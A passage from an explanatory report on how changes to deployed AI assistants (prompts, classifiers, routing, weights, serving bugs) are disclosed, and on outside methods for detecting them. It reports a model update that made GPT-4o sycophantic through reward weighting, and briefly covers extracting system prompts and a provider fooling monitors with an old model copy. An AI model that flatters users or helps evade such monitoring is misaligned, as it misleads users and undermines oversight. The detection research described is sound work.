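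Anthropic's fix did not apply to the API, so a developer who built, say, a counseling service on Fable 5 would presumably have gotten the weaker behavior unless they wrote their own fix.

The most basic record of a change in weights is a dated model name. Claude Opus 4's full identifier ends in 20250514, and the label in the Codex subscriber's log also ended in a date. A new date can alert people to a new version, but they need test results for both versions to know what changed. The weights are also only part of the product. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. But in cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept sending the work to that model.

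### Faults in the software that runs the model

Claude's replies got worse for some users in August 2025 even though Anthropic had not meant to change anything. The company explained in September that three infrastructure bugs had overlapped. One sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected fewer than 1% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised that to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Another bug put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. The third was in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for chips. It interfered with the selection of the next token, so the model could produce the wrong word even with the right weights and the right prompt.

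Many users had suspected that Anthropic was quietly weakening Claude to save money. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Users could hardly have told from outside which was true, since a misconfigured server and a deliberately cheaper model can both make Claude's responses worse. The prompt archive could not have settled the argument, because no instruction in it caused the problem. The bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning in March 2026 was also a fault outside the prompt.

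Companies record faults in their services on public status pages, but these are mainly useful for outages. OpenAI's *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026), an entry from April 20 and 21 labeled "degraded performance", lists the affected products. Two of its updates report that staff had applied a mitigation and that service had recovered. A programmer can use the entry to tell whether the problem is at OpenAI's end, but not whether Monday's answers were wrong.

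GitHub (2026), which offers other companies' models in its programming tools, gave slightly more detail when GPT-5.3-Codex began returning errors on July 20. It attributed the errors to the upstream provider, told users that it was automatically rerouting traffic, and suggested choosing another model. GitHub did not say where it was sending the traffic, so users could not tell from the update whether a different model had answered.

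Failed requests are also easier to detect, because software can count them. When a fault produces fluent but worse answers, the servers may record every request as a success, and no status entry appears until somebody investigates complaints. Anthropic's September account was far more useful than a status entry because it gave dates, causes and the share of requests affected, but it came weeks after the problems began.

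For each layer, the table gives the likely result of comparing two versions of the main published prompt, and a record that would show the change.

| Layer | Would a prompt diff show a change? | What record would? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main system prompt | Yes, if the published copy is current | Dated versions of the full text |
| Tool descriptions and conditional blocks | Only if the developer publishes them too | The complete template, with the condition for each block |
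| Text inserted mid-conversation | No | The text of each insertion and what triggers it |
| Prompts for other products and APIs | No | A separate prompt history for each product and API |
| Classifiers | No | Dated updates, with the rules and the share of requests blocked before and after |
| Routing | No | The answering model's name on every reply, and a dated copy of the routing rules |
| Model weights | No, although new instructions may hint at a fault in training | A dated model name, with test results for the old and new versions |
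| Serving software | No | A postmortem giving the dates, the cause and the share of replies affected |

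## What do behavior changelogs record, and how useful are they?

A behavior changelog entry can record a cause ("We deleted the line about medical questions"), an effect ("The assistant now declines 2% of medical questions, down from 6%") or both.

A company can easily log the cause of a behavior change, since it knows which line it edited or which model it swapped in, but readers then have to guess what the change did. Users care about the effects, but somebody has to measure them, and a company will mostly find the effects it tests for.

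A company may also misjudge which effects of a change matter. *Zeno* (2023), which draws on interviews with 18 people who build AI systems, describes a team whose product relied on detecting filler words such as "um". The team had to switch from Google's speech-to-text service to Amazon's after a model update stopped Google's from detecting them. Google may well have seen this as an improvement, since most people want clean transcripts. If Google had logged the change as "cleaner transcripts", the entry would have been accurate, but the team could easily have ignored it.

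*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers on what they disclose, set a modest standard for changelogs. A developer earned a point for describing each change to its model clearly enough for a technical reader, and each change was supposed to come with a new version number. Editing the system prompt doesn't change the model's version number, so a company could probably have earned the point without logging any prompt edits.

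### The flattery that nobody tested for

OpenAI logged its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, but the entry was little help. It did not mention flattery, because OpenAI had not found any. The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists improvements to memory and to problem-solving in science and math, along with "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

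The problem came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI weights and combines several reward signals. For this update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

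A small shift in weights can be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, training favors the flattering answer when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*,

which simplifies to *w* > 2/7, or about 0.29. At a weight of 0.25 the frank answer wins, and at 0.30 the flattering one does.

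OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Its hands-on testers did not have flattery on their list either. When some testers' unease conflicted with good results from the A/B test, OpenAI relied on the A/B test, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

An honest log of measured effects would therefore have left out the flattery, but a log of causes, such as a new training signal, might have done better. OpenAI had been collecting the thumbs data for a couple of years, and Willison was surprised to learn from its account that the data seemed not to have shaped the model this way before. If OpenAI had announced on April 25 that it was now training on that data, outsiders could have asked whether people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, which is a fairly obvious question even allowing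 for hindsight. A week later, OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

OpenAI logged its return to the older model on April 29. Its release notes have no entry for the prompt edit staff made late on April 27, so for a day or two many people used a combination of model and prompt that does not appear in the notes.

OpenAI published the full account on May 2. Willison, who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the new one to a good postmortem after an outage. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates, as it does for major launches. It also said it would treat behavior problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch.

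### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Describing a change in a model's behavior is hard. In an August 2024 entry on GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that working out how to measure and communicate such changes was "an ongoing area of research in itself". OpenAI could still describe a change well when the effect was simple. In January 2025, for example, it told users that GPT-4o had become a bit more enthusiastic about emoji.

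At first, OpenAI kept this promise reasonably well. On May 12, 2025, it logged an edit to GPT-4o's system instructions meant to make ChatGPT use its image tool when people asked for a picture. On June 7, it followed an announcement about more natural voices with a list of known limitations, including occasional dips in audio quality and unintended sounds resembling ads.

But on June 6, five weeks after the promise, OpenAI had announced that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week before, and the log has no entry for the deployment, so anyone relying on the log learned about the update only when OpenAI withdrew it.

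In an entry from January 22, 2026, titled "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", OpenAI wrote that it was making GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational and better at adapting its tone contextually". The entry identifies the model, the intended effect and the fact that the system prompt changed, which is more than most entries do. But it doesn't include the prompt's wording, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed one sentence or rewrote the whole prompt. On February 10, the company updated the same model again to make its tone "more measured and grounded". That could be a correction of the January edit or a separate project. The model kept its name throughout, so anyone complaining about "GPT-5.2 Instant" that winter would have needed to give the date to identify the version.

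The most revealing entry, from February 4, 2026, concerns how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a question. On January 10, OpenAI had shortened the Standard and Light settings because "we observed users prefer faster responses", and the same update shortened the Extended setting by mistake. OpenAI shortened Standard again on February 3, then restored Extended the next day and explained all these changes in one entry. The entry usefully gives dates, a reason and an admission of error, but it appeared 25 days after the first change, and there is no separate entry from January. In the meantime, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than they had asked for.

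From May 2025 to August 2026, the log has nine entries about behavior changes to models already in use, including the o4-mini withdrawal. Only the entry about voices has a section on known limitations, and none of the nine gives a figure for how much the behavior changed. The log has no launch entries for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, although it records later adjustments to both.

OpenAI can describe an update in more detail, as it did in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), an announcement from August 6. The announcement prints two models' answers to a question about cycling to a San Francisco beach without getting soaked. The older model responds with bullet points on wind, temperature and mist, and the newer one with a few sentences. OpenAI also reports that, on financial, medical and legal questions, responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with the new model.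 But the comparison is with GPT-5.5 Instant, not the GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had released in July, so someone who had been using Sol for a month could not learn from that number what the update had changed. The announcement is also missing from a copy of the model release notes with entries up to August 18.

Users who want to follow changes in behavior therefore have several places to check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* are separate from its model log, and their entries from the autumn of 2026 are mostly about features such as locked chats and a new way to pay in Vietnam. OpenAI's *Changelog* covers the API. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to give shorter answers and use less "overly flattering language". The company had learned to announce this kind of change, and it specified that the update was for people on the Free and Go plans or without an account, and for paying users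 only after they had reached their message limits. The entry appears in a copy of the model log, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, on Releasebot, a site that collects software announcements. A copy of the ChatGPT release notes that runs to October 30 has an entry for the 29th about usage allowances but none about flattery.

Releasebot also records when it first saw each entry. It saw the entry about flattery on the date OpenAI gave it, but it didn't see another entry with the same date, about a revision of the Model Spec, until November 6. Releasebot may have missed that entry, or OpenAI may have added it late under the earlier date. Readers can't tell which from OpenAI's log, because it shows only the date OpenAI chose.

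### Revisions to the Model Spec

The revision history of a model specification shows when a company changed what it wants its models to do. OpenAI dates each version of its Model Spec and keeps the source on GitHub. It said it would not write a blog post about every update, but it summarized five revisions in its model release notes between September 2025 and October 2026.

The September 2025 revision is relevant to prompt edits because, until then, OpenAI's own system messages had the same authority as what are now the root rules. In the Spec, OpenAI also commits never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity, a commitment it restated in March 2026. In February 2025, an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, which would clearly have violated such a rule. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI honors the commitment,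 because it does not publish ChatGPT's prompt. But if a leak showed a biased instruction, they could point to the promise OpenAI had broken.

Any change to published rules has to be explicit, and OpenAI argues that this constrains change. But the model can also change while the rules stay the same. In April 2025, it became sycophantic even though the Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The Spec was still useful then, because it made it hard for OpenAI to claim that the flattery was intended.

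In March 2026 OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and a chart of how well successive models complied with each part of the Spec. Together they connect OpenAI's intentions to measured effects, which neither the Spec nor the release notes had done. OpenAI acknowledges that judging older models by rules written after their release makes the improvement over time look slightly larger than it was.

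On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values and retired most of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new and retired sections. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the revision in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, using a diff made for the review. A reorganization like this makes a diff much less useful, because much of the text had moved or been reworded and Mowshowitz had to pick out what was new and important from many line edits. He concluded that the new version was similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers and so gave little guidance for hard cases. Because the Spec now contains less guidance on style, future revisions will probably reveal less about changes in tone.

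### How long Anthropic took to explain Claude Code's faults

Anthropic published its account of Claude Code's three faults on April 23, 2026, after users had been complaining for weeks. The account confirmed that the complaints were, in Willison's words, "grounded in real problems".

The delay before disclosure differed for each change. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning setting of March 4 in a dialog box when it made the change. It disclosed the bug of March 26 after 28 days, 13 days after fixing it, and the length limit of April 16 after seven days, three days after removing it. The change announced at the outset lasted longest, so an announcement does not guarantee a quick reversal. But users who disliked the new setting knew what to object to and could switch it back, while those who ran into the bug could see only that the assistant was forgetful.

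Anthropic says the complaints were at first hard to tell apart from ordinary grumbling. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general decline. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff who tried to reproduce it, and many employees were not using the public build. The length limit arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, and some users probably blamed the model. A dated public log could have helped users check what had changed when their trouble began.

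Without a changelog, at least one outsider tried to measure the effects directly. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but it closely matches the symptoms Laurenzo found. A lower reasoning setting and a bug that discards earlier reasoning would both be expected to cause similar symptoms. Laurenzo could measure the decline but couldn't tell from the sessions alone that it had several causes.

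As a changelog entry, Anthropic's description of the length limit is better than anything in OpenAI's release notes. Anthropic quotes the instruction word for word, names the affected models, gives the dates and reports a measured effect, the 3% drop on one evaluation. But it doesn't name the evaluation, so readers can't repeat it or judge how much a 3% drop matters. Anthropic also says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, which it doesn't quote. The company has since set up an account on X to explain product decisions and promised to post the same explanations on GitHub.

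### Measuring what an update did

Outside researchers began measuring the effects of model updates before companies described those updates well. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to versions of ChatGPT's models released a few months apart and found that results on some tasks had changed substantially. *Model ChangeLists* (2024) covers "performance changelists", which itemize where a new version does better or worse. A single overall score can't show this. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists both task results and changelists among the earlier ways to detect drift, but notes that they don't show which model is actually answering or how many requests went to a different one.

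Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose something closer to a changelog that the developer can be held to. Before training an update, the developer declares which inputs it should affect, for example medical questions, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of that declaration so that nobody can redraw the boundary later. After training, the old and new models answer the same questions. Any changed answer outside the declared area counts as leakage. In symbols, if *E* is the declared area and Δ(*x*) = 1 when the two models give different answers to input *x*, the leakage is

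λ = P(Δ(*x*) = 1 | *x* is not in *E*).

A company can calculate this on ordinary traffic because it only needs to check whether the two models' answers match, without knowing which answers are right.

The study trained updates on models of various sizes and tested them mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. Updates meant for one field or one policy changed many answers elsewhere, and only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers fell inside the declared area. Those percentages make the problem look worse than it is, because far more questions lie outside the area than inside it. Suppose that 9% of questions are in the area and the update changes 24% of those answers, or about 2% of all answers. If the update also changes just 10% of the other answers, that adds another 9% of all answers, and only about one changed answer in five is in the intended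 area.

Leakage can still do harm that an average hides. Of one model's answers to questions outside medicine, 9.9% changed after a medical update, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. Accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, which a release note might have called a small bonus. A lawyer who relied on the old model could have found that the new one got some questions wrong that the old one had got right.

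Usama and Qadir also trained each update to keep matching the old model's answers on a set of other questions, which cut leakage from several kinds of update by a factor of three to seven. With a few hundred to a few thousand samples, they could then certify that no more than 5% of answers outside the declared area had changed. One of two models lost part of a small gain in medical accuracy as a result of this training.

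For chatbots the results are less encouraging. Computers group users' requests into batches, and changing only the batches altered the substance of 11% to 21% of open-ended replies from the same model. With that much background variation, no update could be certified. The method therefore works better for questions with a definite outcome, such as whether the assistant refuses or which option it recommends, than for questions of tone. A smaller limitation is that the experiments covered training, not prompt edits. But the definition of leakage doesn't depend on training, so a company could run the same comparison on two versions of a prompt.

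### A sample entry

The following entry is for an invented assistant called Harbor. Its makers have changed one instruction about medicines.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Date | Live for 5% of users on March 2, 2027, and for everyone on March 4. First published March 2. |
| Layer | Main system prompt, version 88 to version 89. No change to the model, classifiers or routing. |
| Products affected | Harbor on the web and in the phone apps, on all plans. The API is not affected. |
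| Text removed | "Refer all questions about medicine doses to a doctor." |
| Text added | "Give the dose printed on the label of an over-the-counter medicine. Refer other dosing questions to a pharmacist or doctor." |
| Reason | Users complained that Harbor would not tell them the dose printed on a packet of ibuprofen. |
| Approver's role | Head of health policy, who did not write the edit. |
| Known limitation | Harbor now answers some questions about prescription doses that it should refer to a professional. |
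| How to undo | Restore version 88, which reaches new conversations within 15 minutes. The safety engineer on duty can do this alone, and must if referrals of prescription questions fall below 90%. |

The entry would come with test results. Harbor's makers ran the old prompt twice to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

| Test | Old prompt | Old prompt, second run | New prompt |
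| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the label dose of an over-the-counter medicine (400 questions) | 212 | 207 | 371 |
| Refers a question about a prescription dose (400 questions) | 392 | 394 | 377 |
| Declines a medical question that is not about doses (1,000 questions) | 31 | 36 | 33 |

The edit raised the share of label questions answered from about 53% to 93%, as intended. The result for other medical questions is within the range of the two old runs, so there is no sign of a change. But Harbor failed to refer 23 prescription questions, compared with 6 and 8 in the old runs, and that difference is too large to attribute to chance. If the company had left out that test, the entry would have described only an improvement, as most release notes do. Publishing the exact wording makes such an omission riskier, because a reader who sees that the old line covered all medicines may well wonder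 about prescriptions.

In an emergency, a company can publish the date, which layer changed and the wording as soon as the edit goes live, then add the test results when it has them. OpenAI could have published an entry for its April 2025 edit to ChatGPT's prompt by Monday morning.

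## Can outsiders check that the published prompt is the one in use?

Outsiders can detect a change in a product much more easily than they can confirm that it is running on the published prompt. They can detect a change just by comparing the product's current behavior with its earlier behavior, but to confirm the prompt they need to know how the product would behave when running on it.

### Why a model's own report is weak evidence

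Outsiders can try to get the model to recite its instructions and compare the result with the published page, but the recitation may be inaccurate. People often succeed in getting a model to recite its prompt, and *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao et al., 2026) cites success rates above 80% on commercial systems. However, the model generates the recitation one token at a time, and nothing forces it to copy its input faithfully. It may tidy up the wording, skip a passage or invent one.

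Once a prompt is published on the web, a model can pick it up through search or training and repeat it while running on different instructions. This may have happened when Grok 4 Heavy produced text resembling the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. So even an exact match with the published prompt doesn't prove that the model is running on it.

Testers can get somewhat better evidence by asking the model for its prompt in several separate conversations. If ten conversations produce the same 500 words, the model is probably copying them from somewhere, since invented text would vary. The tester still doesn't know whether those words are the whole prompt, or what text turning on web search would add.

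### Comparing answers instead

A better check is to examine the model's answers to ordinary questions rather than its statements about its prompt. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, called Prompt Detective. It is meant for companies that suspect somebody has copied their secret prompt, but it works equally well with a public one.

To create a reference, the tester runs the same model with the published prompt, usually through an API. The tester then asks the reference and the live product the same questions, several times each. A separate embedding model turns every answer into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester averages the lists for each side and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction.

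Two sets of answers will differ a little even under identical prompts, because the software picks tokens partly at random. To estimate how much difference chance would produce, the tester pools both sides' answers to each question, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and recalculates the similarity. After many shuffles, the *p*-value is the share in which the similarity was no higher than between the original two sets. If it is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, the tester concludes that the prompts differ.

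Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, used this test to look for ideological edits. In one experiment, they added a religious identity to a short, neutral prompt. In another, they told the model that it believed a political conspiracy theory and should let this guide its answers without mentioning it. They ran both experiments on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with 100 pairs of prompts per model in each, including some identical pairs to measure false alarms. GPT-4o wrote five test questions for each experiment, and those for the conspiracy experiment were about politics in general. A third experiment used Grok 4's published prompt and a version that Kröger and Barkett rewrote to favor a conservative Christian worldview.

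| Experiment | Edits missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious identity (three models) | 9 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Hidden conspiracy belief (three models) | 1 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Grok 4's published prompt | 0 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These results are very good, particularly for the hidden beliefs, which an ordinary user might never have noticed. The Grok row is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 37 comparisons involved the same edit. Still, regular tests like these could greatly raise the chance of catching a subtle edit from behavior alone, even at a company that publishes nothing. The tester has to ask about the right subject, though, since five questions about religion might not reveal an instruction about South Africa.

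The test can show that two prompts differ, but when it finds no difference, the result is only "insufficient evidence", because a larger sample or other questions might have revealed one. The test can also be too sensitive. Kröger and Barkett note that in Levin and colleagues' experiments, typing errors in a prompt were enough to produce a detectable shift. A company could therefore fail the test because it fixed a spelling mistake in its prompt before updating the public page.

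The test also assumes that the app and the API run the same model. If the company runs slightly different versions, the answers may differ even when the prompts match. A hidden prompt on the API, like the one Willison found behind GPT-5, would also distort the answers used as the reference. Even so, a test like this might have shown on the night of July 7, 2025 that xAI's repository did not match what the @grok bot was running.

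Chen and colleagues ask the looser question of whether a service's answers are closer to those given under a known prompt than to those given under an unrelated prompt in the same field. For each of eight sets of questions, they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated prompt. They collected 288,000 responses from models by Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They measured success by AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen answer given under the paraphrase looks closer to the original than one given under the unrelated prompt. Guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.876 when the compared answers came from the same model and 0.725 when they came from different models.

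A single answer is weak evidence, but a tester can combine many. In these experiments, a single question gave the right result 78.6% of the time. If the questions were independent, a majority vote over 25 of them would be right more than 99.9% of the time. They aren't fully independent, so the real figure is probably lower.

Testers should ask questions whose answers depend heavily on the prompt. The prompt accounted for about 43% of the variation in answers to math word problems but under 2% for general-knowledge questions, many of which, such as "What is the capital of France?", have one standard answer whatever the instructions.

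This method works better for a company looking for copies of its prompt than for a member of the public checking a published one. It counts a paraphrase as a match, so it would probably also pass a prompt that differed from the published one by only one bad sentence.

### Watching for any change

A tester who only wants to know whether something has changed doesn't need the prompt and barely needs the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the log probabilities that some APIs return along with the text. A log probability is the logarithm of the chance a model assigns to a possible next token. A chance of 82% has a log probability of about −0.20, and less likely tokens have lower values.

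The method has five steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request a reply of one token, with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. The services that offer this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request several times. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because servers process requests in batches of varying size and on different chips.
3. Collect a second set of replies later.
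4. Average each token's log probability within each set. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value in that list, since the true value can't be higher.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences across all *n* tokens.

If *a*ᵢ is the average for token *i* in the first set and *b*ᵢ its average in the second, the result is

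S = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

Suppose the API returns only two tokens, with these averages:

| Token | Before | After | Absolute difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Hello" | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| "It" | −1.90 | −1.60 | 0.30 |

Then S = (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from about 82% to 70%, and the probability of "It" has risen from 15% to 20%.

A permutation test like Prompt Detective's can show whether 0.225 is more than this service's normal variation. With ten replies in each set, the tester pools all 20, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. If only 4 of 1,000 such splits produce an S of 0.225 or more, the *p*-value is 0.004, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

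The probabilities for the first token of a reply depend on the entire deployed prompt and on nearly all the model's weights. A change aimed at one subject, such as medical advice, will therefore usually shift them slightly, even in the reply to an unrelated message like "x".

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They had retrained some very slightly, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The method's AUC for telling altered models from originals was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly giving the models an algebra test and 0.670 for comparing 50-token replies. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint (the address at which a provider offers a particular model) hourly for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra test and $146 for the reply comparison. All 290 alterations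 were to weights, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the method catches prompt edits.

They then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose customers might have expected the published weights to stay the same. The 14 xAI endpoints had one suspected change, to Grok 4, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints had none.

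Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The false alarms are probably few, because the rule for reporting a change was much stricter than the permutation test. S had to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. Some strictness is necessary, since a tester who checked every hour and accepted any *p*-value below 0.05 would get about 438 false alarms a year from each endpoint. But under this rule, small changes go unreported. The worked example, with an S of 0.225, would not have counted, and a one-sentence prompt edit could easily produce an S that low. The absence of reported changes for OpenAI therefore doesn't show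 that nothing changed there.

Monitoring also depends on providers returning the numbers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, 164 of 710 working endpoints returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raised the cost of a method that needs only one. OpenAI's own API still allowed shorter requests. A provider could also learn to recognize the test query and answer it from an old copy of the model, though getting caught would look far worse than making an unannounced update.

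### A version that needs only text

Earlier tests that used only text needed a lot of it. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had each of five OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets, then compared features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. B3IT, the method Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only 15 very short replies per check.

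B3IT runs the model at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most likely token. Most inputs then produce the same first token every time. But for a few inputs, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations in the servers determine which one is picked. Even a small change to the model will usually break the tie, so that one of the two tokens is picked every time.

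Finding border inputs takes no inside knowledge. The tester sends many random short inputs three times each and keeps any that get more than one answer. At least 73% of the 131 endpoints tested had one. The tester then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs, and collects three more replies to each at every later check. Three replies to an evenly balanced input will all match by chance a quarter of the time, so one input is weak evidence. All five inputs will do this only about once in a thousand checks, since (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024.

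On a benchmark similar to the one for log probabilities, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. B3IT costs roughly 16 times as much as tracking log probabilities, but a hobbyist could afford either, and B3IT also works on services that don't return log probabilities.

In a 23-day trial that checked 53 endpoints once a day, B3IT found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry from January 29, 2026, in which the hosting company Together AI recorded that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The match confirmed both the alarm and the changelog entry, while most entries in such logs have no independent confirmation.

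B3IT has had little testing on anything like a consumer chatbot. The search for border inputs covered 131 endpoints, all of them cheap, and left out any where a one-letter message counted as more than ten input tokens. That filter would tend to exclude services that add a long system prompt and include it in the count. The 23-day trial drew on an earlier list of endpoints, but both sets were APIs for programmers.

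### Which layer changed?

These tests measure only the model's output. A new line in the prompt, a round of retraining and a move to different chips can all shift that output in the same way, by altering the probability of the next token. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to distinguish these causes because they think customers should hear about any lasting change that affects outputs. That is reasonable for a programmer whose product has stopped working, but someone looking for unreviewed prompt edits also needs to know whether the prompt caused the change.

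Miao and colleagues' test is meant to catch resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. It repeatedly asks a service to choose from a short list, such as letters or colors. They kept the model the same and changed only its system prompt or settings, in 26 ways. With changes as small as an instruction to answer in lowercase, the test flagged DeepSeek's Flash model in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits when the change was minor, such as a neutral system prompt. A customer who relied on the test might have wrongly accused a reseller of swapping models when only the prompt had changed.

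Mathematical work from 2024 can narrow the possibilities. In the last step before choosing a token, a model multiplies an internal list of numbers, *h*, by a fixed matrix of weights, *W*, to get a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary:

*ℓ* = *Wh*.

The internal list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated that the list in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary had around 100,000 tokens. The model therefore can't produce every combination of scores. They call the set of combinations it can produce the model's image, which depends only on *W*.

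A model might have two internal numbers and a matrix that turns them into scores for three tokens, with the third score always equal to the sum of the other two. One prompt gives scores of 2, 1 and 3, and an edited prompt gives 1, 1.5 and 2.5. In both cases the third score is the sum of the others. If the scores later become 2, 1 and 3.4, the matrix must have changed, because editing the prompt can't change the matrix or break that sum.

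Finlayson and colleagues interpret the combinations as follows:

| Scores | Image | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | An edit to a hidden prompt, or retraining that left *W* alone |
| Changed | Changed in a limited, regular way | A cheap form of retraining called LoRA |
| Changed | Changed | Full retraining |

The method can rule out a prompt edit as the whole explanation, but it can't confirm one, because partial retraining looks the same and new hardware presumably would look much the same too. The method is also expensive. Finding the image of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo costs an estimated $400 to $2,700 or so, depending on how the API behaves. It also requires an API that lets users adjust the scores of individual tokens, and providers can withdraw that feature.

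A published change history offers an easier way to narrow down the cause of a shift in behavior. Suppose a tester detects a shift on the same day that the company's archive records a prompt edit. The tester can run the same model through the API with the old and new prompts, as The New York Times did with Grok, and see whether swapping them reproduces the shift. If it does, the edit is probably the cause; if it doesn't, something outside the published prompt has changed. Testers can also monitor the model with no company prompt attached, because a shift there points to the weights or the servers. The app and the API may run on different machines or different versions of the model, so none of this is proof, but it would give outsiders a specific question to put to the company.

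### Testing the apps that people use

All these methods work best on an API, where the tester controls nearly everything the model receives. In an app, the company adds the date, the user's saved memories, material from past chats and web search results. Anthropic puts the date in Claude's prompt, so the deployed prompt changes daily by design, and a sufficiently sensitive test would detect a change every day. Most apps also don't show log probabilities or let users set the temperature, so testers can only compare ordinary answers.

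A tester could open new accounts, turn off memory and search, and compare answers collected on the same day. This removes most of the interference, but the results then apply only to new accounts with those features off. The test would miss a bad instruction in the block of the prompt used for web search.

Split testing, such as OpenAI's A/B tests, makes a published prompt harder to check. If a company tries an edited prompt on 5% of accounts, chosen at random, a tester with one account has a 95% chance of never seeing it. With 20 accounts, the chance of missing it is still 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and it takes 59 accounts to bring that below 5%. Two testers can also correctly report different results because their accounts were given different prompts.

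Miao and colleagues offer a partial check for services that mix two models. In their simulations, each request had a fixed chance of going to the substitute model, and they estimated that chance from the pattern of replies. When half the requests went to the substitute, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 replies to each of five questions, and less than two points with 500 replies to each. The same method should work for two prompts if the tester has both texts. But it assumes that the service chooses between versions separately for each request. If a company instead assigns each account to one version, all replies to a single account come from that version.

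### Signed logs and attested hardware

The company could remove much of this guesswork by supplying proof. The simplest kind is a signed, append-only log. Each time the company changes a prompt, it adds an entry with the new text and the date, and signs the entry with a digital key that only it holds. Each entry also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so that

*f*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *f*ₙ₋₁),

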